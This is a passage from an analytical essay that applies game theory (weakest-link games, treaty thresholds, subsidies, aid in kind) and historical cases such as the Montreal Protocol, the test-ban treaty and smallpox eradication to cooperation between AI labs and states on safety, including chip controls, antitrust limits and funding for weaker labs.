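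The nine may not enforce the clause. If the tenth country refuses to join, they would each still gain 1.7 by going ahead without it, and the tenth would gain 2.7 without contributing. A country that expects the others to drop the clause will therefore refuse. A strict clause is believable only if the remaining members would be better off abandoning the agreement when one country refuses. That is the case for a weakest-link danger, but not for a danger that falls a little with each member that joins.

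Barrett argued that trade restrictions can solve this problem. Suppose members of the treaty stop trading with non-members, and each country loses 0.15 for every partner it stops trading with. If six of the other nine countries are members, a country that joins loses 1.15, made up of a net cost of 0.7 and 0.45 in lost trade with the three remaining outsiders. Staying out loses it only 0.9 in trade with the members, so it stays out. If seven are members, joining costs 1 and staying out costs 1.05, so it joins. A clause requiring eight members would therefore put the treaty past its tipping point, and the last two countries would choose to join.

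### When nobody knows where the danger begins

A physical threshold is most useful to negotiators if they know where it is. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with 500 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and another ten at €1 each, and every chip bought paid each group member €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than a target number, every member lost €15. The students announced non-binding pledges and then chose once how many chips to buy. Some groups knew that the target was 150 chips, and the others knew only the range from which a computer would draw it.

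| Target | Groups that avoided the loss | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 for certain, while the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None, though one group lowered its risk by 7% | 18% |

The theory had predicted a sudden change of this kind. An expensive chip costs its buyer 95 cents after the 5-cent return. If the range is 10 chips wide, one more chip lowers the risk of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50. If the range is 20 chips wide, the same chip is worth only 75 cents. The chip's value equals its cost when the range is 15.8 chips wide (€15 divided by €0.95). Players want to match each other's contributions when the range is narrower than that, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma when it is wider.

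A group of ten could reach the target of 150 even if two members bought nothing, because the other eight could buy 160 chips between them. This makes the success with that target less surprising. Reaching 200 would have required every member to buy all the chips they could.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), an earlier experiment by the same researchers, reports that uncertainty about the size of the loss matters much less than uncertainty about the threshold that triggers it. Still, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

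Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be, or how careless its developer, before a catastrophe becomes possible. That uncertainty is too wide for full cooperation unless labs think the loss would be enormous. In the experiment's formula, a loss ten times larger moves the dividing line from 15.8 chips to 158, so full cooperation is an equilibrium even when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Labs may therefore cooperate despite the uncertainty if they take the danger seriously, but probably won't if they consider it modest. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when a natural threshold is too uncertain to deter anyone, countries need to add penalties of their own. A limit written into an agreement, such as a maximum size for training runs, is also a threshold whose position everyone knows.

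### Two treaties

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear test explosions. It enters into force only when 44 named states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors have ratified it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, needed 11 ratifications to enter into force, from states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals.

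| | Test-Ban Treaty | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Legal threshold | All 44 named states | 11 states with two-thirds of consumption |
| Time from signature to force | Not in force | About 15 months |
| Treatment of outsiders | No trade penalty | Members restrict trade in the chemicals with them |
| Effect of one outsider | Can start a new round of testing | Adds to the damage in proportion to its emissions |

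The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 specified states ratify it, so any one of them can block it. Even if each had an independent 98% chance of ratifying, all 44 would ratify only 41% of the time. Nine ratifications were missing after Russia withdrew its own in 2023. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel had signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed. Some of these states have said they are waiting for others.

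Nuclear testing largely stopped even though the treaty is not in force, perhaps because the main nuclear powers saw little need for more tests and expected their rivals to resume if they did. From 1999 to 2024, North Korea was the only country known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion. An international network of sensors is already operating and detected all six North Korean tests, but inspectors can't demand access to a site until the treaty is in force.

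The Montreal Protocol started without most of the world, but every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Barrett and Dannenberg cite its trade restrictions as a good example of enforcement that works. Other conditions helped, including affordable substitutes for the chemicals, a fund for poorer countries, and an ozone layer that could survive a few latecomers. The protocol is therefore a good guide to recruiting outsiders, but it doesn't show that an agreement can restrain an outsider able to cause a disaster alone.

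An AI treaty that copied its weighted threshold could take effect without China, because American companies own over two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. A better rule would set a separate threshold for each bloc.

### The White House accord

Five American labs and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. "Super Intelligence" here refers to AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan built on independent audits and internal controls. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), the plan also provides for oversight by company boards and is voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White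 House was considering whether to make it binding.

The five labs that signed are the only American labs within about nine months of the frontier. None of the four Chinese labs signed, and neither did Microsoft, which trains its own models.

The accord was easy to sign because it covers how each company supervises itself, which a company can do regardless of what its rivals decide. It doesn't address speed, and it carries no legal penalty for breaking it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police.

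How much such an accord could achieve depends again on how risks combine. Suppose nine labs each have an independent 5% risk of causing a catastrophe. If the five American labs cut theirs to 1%, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe rises from 63% to 77%, about half the improvement if all nine did so. If the least careful lab alone determines the outcome, and that lab is outside the accord, the chance doesn't rise.

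### Proposals for wider coalitions

Several plans, including Amodei's, would go further. In 2024 the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed "Chips for Peace", a club of states that would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with other members, and use their control of the chip supply to stop outsiders from undercutting them. Its design is close to that of the Montreal Protocol, with chips in place of ozone-depleting chemicals.

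Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence to be lethal by default, published a draft treaty in 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above a fixed size and kept large groups of chips in monitored facilities. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe Team Human, a new public movement that demands an international deal to slow AI down.

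Climate diplomats have debated for years whether to start with a small group of countries. *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations* (Gosnell and Tavoni, 2017) reports that most experts see small agreements and universal talks as compatible. It also reports that many people saw a joint announcement by the United States and China as an attempt to get less willing countries to act.

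A club of democracies is easier to form than one that includes China, but it leaves the most capable outsiders free to continue, and perhaps more inclined to. A core of the United States and China would be harder to negotiate but would leave far fewer dangerous outsiders. If the physical threshold includes both countries, an agreement that starts without one of them would be in force and burden its members, but might achieve nothing (the second row of the first table). It could still be worthwhile as a step towards the larger agreement, if its members can safely wait for that.

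### Could the members stop an outsider?

An agreement that would fail if even one party defected might still work without every lab and state if its members can keep outsiders from building dangerous systems. Chip controls are the most direct method, and how well they work depends on how much computing power a dangerous system needs.

The draft treaty bans training runs of 10²⁴ operations or more. An H100 chip performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 1,000 of them would finish such a run in about a month. The 100,000 or so chips that reached China through unofficial channels in 2024 could do it in seven hours. A run a thousand times larger would occupy the same chips for more than nine months. Controls with ordinary leaks can therefore delay an outsider that needs the largest runs, but not one that can do harm with a small run. As training methods improve,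 training an equally dangerous model takes fewer chips, so the controls have to become tighter to have the same effect.

Restricting market access works more slowly. It persuades an outsider only if the lost sales are worth more than the advantage of racing, and a lab that expects to win a decisive lead may accept the loss. State funding or a large home market would also reduce the loss. The threat is more useful for recruiting undecided commercial labs, just as trade restrictions helped recruit countries to the Montreal Protocol.

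Monitoring can't stop anyone by itself, but it helps members know when to respond. It also produces false alarms, which become more likely as the number of labs grows. If inspectors check nine labs every month and each check has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a violation, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 66%. An agreement that ended after one reported violation would probably not last two years. If a second, independent check with the same error rate had to confirm each violation, the yearly chance of ending the agreement by mistake would fall to about 1%.

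Chip controls come closest of the three to protecting members from a spoiler, but only against dangers that require a lot of computing power.

### What competition law permits

Labs can't simply agree among themselves to slow down, because American law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay products or limit research could be one. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that competition would lead to unsafe buildings. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required.

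Many useful steps carry much less risk. A lab may decide on its own to pause, and labs may jointly ask a government for regulation. They can usually develop technical safety standards together and share information about hazards if they don't discuss prices, release dates or other commercial plans. European law can also exempt an agreement that benefits consumers, if the restriction is necessary for the benefit and leaves enough competition.

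Excluding an outsider is legally riskier for the labs than restraining themselves. If Nvidia and the five labs agreed to deny chips to a careless rival, a court could treat the agreement as a boycott by the rival's competitors, even if they were right about the danger. An informal request from the White House would probably not protect them. Governments can lawfully restrict a rival's access to chips through measures such as export controls and licensing. Congress could also pass an antitrust exemption for safety agreements. The Defense Production Act already lets the president approve some voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and it gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The labs can write audit standards on their own, but they need a government to act if they want a common limit on development speed or a ban on supplying outsiders.

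## Can helping the weakest participants raise everyone's safety?

A player in a weakest-link game may make a low effort because it lacks money or skill, or because it prefers the result of doing less. Other players can provide funding to fix a lack of money, and training or tools to fix a lack of skill. They have a selfish reason to do so, since the lowest effort limits what they all get. Such help does much less to change a player that prefers to do less.

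### Paying for a third player's effort

Suppose three players are in a minimum-effort game with efforts from 1 to 7. Two have an effort cost, c, of 0.5 per unit, and the third is less efficient, with c = 1.2. Raising its effort from 1 to 7 would gain the third player at most 6 and cost it 7.2, so it chooses 1 even if it is sure the others will choose 7. The other two then do best by choosing 1 as well.

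A subsidy of 0.3 for each unit above 1 lowers the third player's cost to 0.9 per unit. Going from 1 to 7 then takes a total subsidy of 1.8 and leaves the third player 0.6 better off. The other two players gain 3 each before they pay for the subsidy.

| Player | Everyone chooses 1 | Everyone chooses 7, no subsidy | Everyone chooses 7, the efficient players split the subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each efficient player | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
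| Third player | −0.2 | −1.4 | 0.4 |

The subsidy makes high effort worthwhile for the third player only if it trusts the other two. With a cost of 0.9, it needs to be 90% sure that both will choose 7. A subsidy of 0.7 per unit would lower the required confidence to 50%, but would cost 4.2 and leave the efficient players with a gain of only 0.9 each. The smallest subsidy that works in theory may therefore be too small in practice.

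If the third player lacks the skill to raise its effort above 2, paying it more won't help until someone teaches it how.

Now suppose the third player is as efficient as the others but wins a prize of 10 if it chooses 1 while they choose 7. It would earn 10.5 by being careless and 3.5 by being careful, so the others would have to pay it 7, which is more than the 6 they would gain together. Paying a reluctant player also gives the others a reason to pretend to be reluctant.

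### Money or help in kind?

Caparros and Finus (2016) trace the formal theory of such transfers to work by Simon Vicary in 1990, Richard Cornes in 1993, and Vicary and Sandler in *Weakest-link public goods* (2002). In these models, players match the lowest contribution, so the player with the least to give limits everyone. A rich player can therefore gain by giving that player some of its wealth.

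In *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007) describe a version with two countries. Each country first decides how much to give the other, then how much to spend on its own part of a public good. The smaller of the two amounts spent determines the benefit to both. Each country is willing to spend up to two thirds of its wealth on the good if the other matches it.

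Suppose the rich country has 9 units of wealth and the poor one has 1. Without aid, the poor country spends 0.67 on the good, and the rich one has no reason to spend more. The rich country does best by giving away 3 units, whether in money or in kind, but the results differ:

- If it gives money, the poor country has 4 units. It spends 2.67 on the good and keeps 1.33 for itself.
- If it pays for the good directly, all 3 units go into it. The poor country spends nothing more and keeps its original 1 unit.

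Help in kind is better for the donor than cash here because the recipient can't spend any of it on something else. The advantage disappears if the recipient would also have spent its own money on the good, since it can cut that spending when help arrives. In this model, the two forms of aid have the same effect when the poor country has between about 14% and 40% of the combined wealth. Above 40%, the rich country gains nothing by giving.

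Help in kind can also cost the donor less than giving money if the donor is more efficient than the recipient. In the three-player example, an efficient player could do a quarter of the third player's extra work, or 1.5 units, at a cost of 0.75. The third player would do the other 4.5 units at a cost of 5.4. It would again gain 0.6, but the help would cost the donor 0.75 instead of 1.8. The donor would have to do its share in step with the third player, because each further unit would still cost the third player more than it gained. If the two sides are equally efficient, this advantage disappears, and Vicary and Sandler found that money can then be the better choice.

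Lei and colleagues tested the two kinds of aid, money and help in kind, with 140 students in New Zealand, who stayed in the same pairs for 30 rounds. They designed the experiment so that, in theory, both would work equally well. The table shows the average level of the public good from round 11 on.

| Wealth of rich and poor player | Aid in money | Aid in kind | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25 and 3.75 | 2.42 | 2.20 | 3 |
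| 8.25 and 1.75 | 2.46 | 2.77 | 3 |

Giving money worked better than giving help in kind when the players were fairly equal, mainly because their contributions matched more closely. Help in kind worked better when they were very unequal, mainly because poor players who were given money spent too much of it on themselves. When donors could choose, they preferred help in kind in both cases, although it wasn't always in their interest. Each condition had only 10 to 18 pairs, so these differences are only suggestive.

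The gains from giving were large when inequality was large. In the experiment's payoff table, a rich player who gave 3 of its 8.25 units could raise its own payoff from 19 to 27 and its partner's from 9 to 25. But each pair had only one possible donor, so that player could not wait for someone else to give.

### Who pays?

In the three-player example, either efficient player could pay the whole 1.8 and still gain 1.2, but would gain 3 if the other paid. Bayer and Urpelainen (2013), in *Funding global public goods*, describe the general problem that possible donors want others to provide the money.

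Having more potential donors can make help less likely. Suppose one player needs help, and each potential donor decides separately whether to pay the full bill. If all the donors behave alike, then in equilibrium each pays with a probability that leaves every donor facing a 60% chance that nobody else will pay, which makes paying and waiting equally good.

| Possible donors | Chance that a particular donor pays | Chance that nobody pays |
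|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 36% |
| 3 | 23% | 46% |
| 8 | 7% | 56% |

A larger group is also likely to include more players who need help. If two players each need 1.8, the total is 3.6, which is more than any one donor gains. Helping only one of them achieves nothing, because the other still sets the minimum. The donors then face a weakest-link game of their own, unless they agree in advance how to divide the total. With such an agreement, a large group could be better at helping its weakest players than a small one, because eight donors could cover the 3.6 by giving 0.45 each.

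### Smallpox

The campaign against smallpox shows how much such help can achieve and how reluctant donors can be. In 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified programme, the disease was still circulating in 31 countries and territories that were home to more than a billion people. It infected 10 to 15 million people a year and killed perhaps 1.5 to 2 million. The last natural outbreak came in October 1977.

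*Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter in the history of the campaign by Fenner, Henderson and colleagues (1988), puts international spending from 1967 to 1979 at $98 million. The affected countries spent about $200 million of their own. Donors supplied vaccine, needles, vehicles and experienced staff. WHO also paid for petrol and travel, because local teams often had fuel for only a few days a month. It advanced this money in instalments, and the staff had to account for each before receiving the next.

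Most of the affected countries wanted to get rid of smallpox. *Eradication versus control* (Barrett, 2004) estimates that India stood to gain about $150 million a year at an extra cost of $17 million, and says India had failed earlier because it lacked technical and managerial expertise. According to *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, Donald Henderson, who led the campaign, wrote that most affected countries spent little more on eradication than they had been spending on control. The help therefore worked largely by making existing spending more effective.

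Ethiopia was a harder case. *Towards the endgame and beyond* notes that famine was a much bigger problem there than the mild form of smallpox then circulating. But Ethiopia had nothing to gain from keeping the disease, so outside staff and equipment could make up for the low priority it gave smallpox.

The United States saved about $150 million a year once it could stop vaccinating, so it could have paid the whole international cost and recovered the money within a year. Yet Barrett reports in *Global Disease Eradication* that cash donations from all countries came to less than $200,000 a year for the first seven years. Barrett suggests that the United States hoped others would contribute and thought it fair that they should. The benefits were also spread so thinly within each country that nobody lobbied hard for them.

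Eradicating a disease is close to a true weakest-link problem. The disease survives if vaccination falls below a critical level in even one country where it can circulate, and extra vaccination elsewhere can't make up for that. If each infected person would infect six others in a population with no immunity, as with polio, the critical level is five sixths of the population.

The resemblance has limits. Rich countries could protect themselves by continuing to vaccinate, and each country that eliminated smallpox benefited immediately, even while others still had it. The last country may also have less reason to act than the first, because it imports fewer infections as its neighbours succeed. Barrett shows that it may then prefer not to eliminate the disease, although the world as a whole would gain if it did. Outside funding could be enough to change its decision in that case, but reassurance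 alone would not.

Rivals can cooperate on this kind of help. In 1958, a Soviet delegate proposed eradicating smallpox worldwide, and CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication* describes how the United States and the Soviet Union led the effort during the Cold War. A smallpox vaccine gave neither country a military advantage over the other. Help with AI may be harder to separate from the rivalry between the countries providing it.

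### The Multilateral Fund

The Montreal Protocol's members set up the Multilateral Fund in the early 1990s to help developing countries replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that by 2025 donors had pledged $5.14 billion and the fund had paid out $3.90 billion of it. By June 2026, the fund had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries. These projects include national ozone offices, training for technicians and customs officers, and help with new regulations.

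The recipients have completely phased out several of the most damaging groups of chemicals, including the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The Fund is only partly responsible, since trade restrictions and affordable substitutes also gave countries reasons to switch. The Fund's more recent work covers HFCs, replacements that don't harm the ozone layer but do warm the climate. HFC use in developing countries began to fall in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

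Damage to the ozone layer depends on the total amount of chemicals released, so protecting it is not a weakest-link problem. In line with this, the Fund gave about $350 million to countries that used only small amounts of the chemicals and $3.7 billion to the others. In a weakest-link problem, the money would have to go wherever care was lowest, however small the country.

The Fund deals with the problem of waiting donors by setting each donor's share of contributions every three years. Donors can still argue about the total. In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, down from $965 million for the previous three years. Only $360 million of the new total is new money. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that a technical panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. The Ozone Secretariat calls the agreed sum adequate, but EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron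 una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates disagreed.

Achieving 90% of planned emissions cuts still brings most of the climate benefit. A shortfall matters more in a weakest-link problem. If nine careless labs each need help and the money runs out after eight, the ninth can still cause the disaster.

### What help do AI labs need?

Some safety work costs about the same for a small lab as for a large one. A $20 million testing programme would take 0.04% of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spend on computing in 2026, but 4% of a $500 million budget. A small lab may also lack specialists in security or dangerous biology. Shared tools and outside experts could remove much of this disadvantage.

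Several programmes already provide help of this kind:

| Programme | Size | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, started in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists | More than $10 million at the start | Grants to independent researchers |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, launched in 2024 | C$50 million over five years | A government centre for research and testing |
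| Alignment Project, launched in July 2025 by Britain's AI Security Institute and partners | £15 million at first, £27 million by February 2026 | Grants and computing for research on controlling AI |
| Inspect (AI Security Institute, 2024) and Petri (Anthropic, 2025) | Free software | Tools for testing models |

These figures are budgets rather than actual spending. They are very small by the industry's standards, and £27 million would pay for about six hours of OpenAI's computing in 2026. Most of the money goes to researchers and governments, and none of these programmes was designed to find the least careful lab near the frontier and raise its standards. Such a lab can use the free tools, but doing so is voluntary.

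Funding a national institute helps most if the country has labs or large data centres to inspect. In a country without them, it would do little to prevent a disaster at a frontier lab, but it could help the government respond to misuse of models whose weights anyone can download.

Taking care in a race may hurt a lab most by delaying it, and grants of this size can't make up for that loss. In Gan's example with three labs, a lab that delays by a month loses 2.75% of the value of its stake in the industry. If that stake were worth $100 billion, compensation would be $2.75 billion a month, roughly 75 times the Alignment Project's total funding. Aid is therefore much better suited to paying for testing and security than to persuading a lab to slow down.

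### When help makes the race more dangerous

A lab that receives $10 million for safety may move $10 million of its own from safety to speed. Diverting money this way only reduces the benefit of aid in the foreign-aid model, but in an AI race it can add to the danger. Labs may respond to better safety by going faster, as with the safety requirements in Gan's model.

This matters most if only the first powerful system can cause a catastrophe. In the earlier example of five labs at 1% and one at 20%, the overall risk is then 4.2% if each lab is equally likely to finish first. Help that halves the sixth lab's risk lowers the total to 2.5% if its chance of winning stays at one in six. But if the lab also uses the help to speed up, and its chance of winning rises above about 35%, the overall risk is higher than it was without the help.

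Help can also spread dangerous knowledge. A detailed test of whether a model can assist with biological weapons may contain instructions useful for making them. Some safety methods also make models more capable or easier to sell. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, grew partly out of safety research and helped turn language models into popular products.

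The table ranks the forms of help from least to most exposed to these problems. The order is a judgement, since nobody has tested it.

| Form of help | What it supplies | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing that gives the lab only the results | Skill and money | A good result may speed up a release |
| Security staff and tools | Skill and money | A careless lab's secrets become safer too |
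| Funding for national institutes | Skill in government | Trained staff may leave for the labs |
| Shared safety methods and test software | Skill | Some methods also improve capability |
| Subsidised computing | Money | The lab may train stronger models with it |
| Cash | Money | The lab may spend it on anything |

Outside testing comes first because it gives the recipient very little it could use for other purposes. Security help may slow the spread of dangerous models by making their weights harder to steal, but giving this help unconditionally to a lab that hides its work from inspectors would be a mistake.

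Donors can make the riskier forms of help safer by keeping control of what they provide. They could run approved safety experiments for a lab on their own machines instead of giving it chips. They could also release help in instalments, as WHO does, each only after an auditor confirms how the lab used the last. To keep the lab from cutting its own safety budget in response, they could require it to maintain its previous safety spending, though an auditor would need access to its accounts to check.
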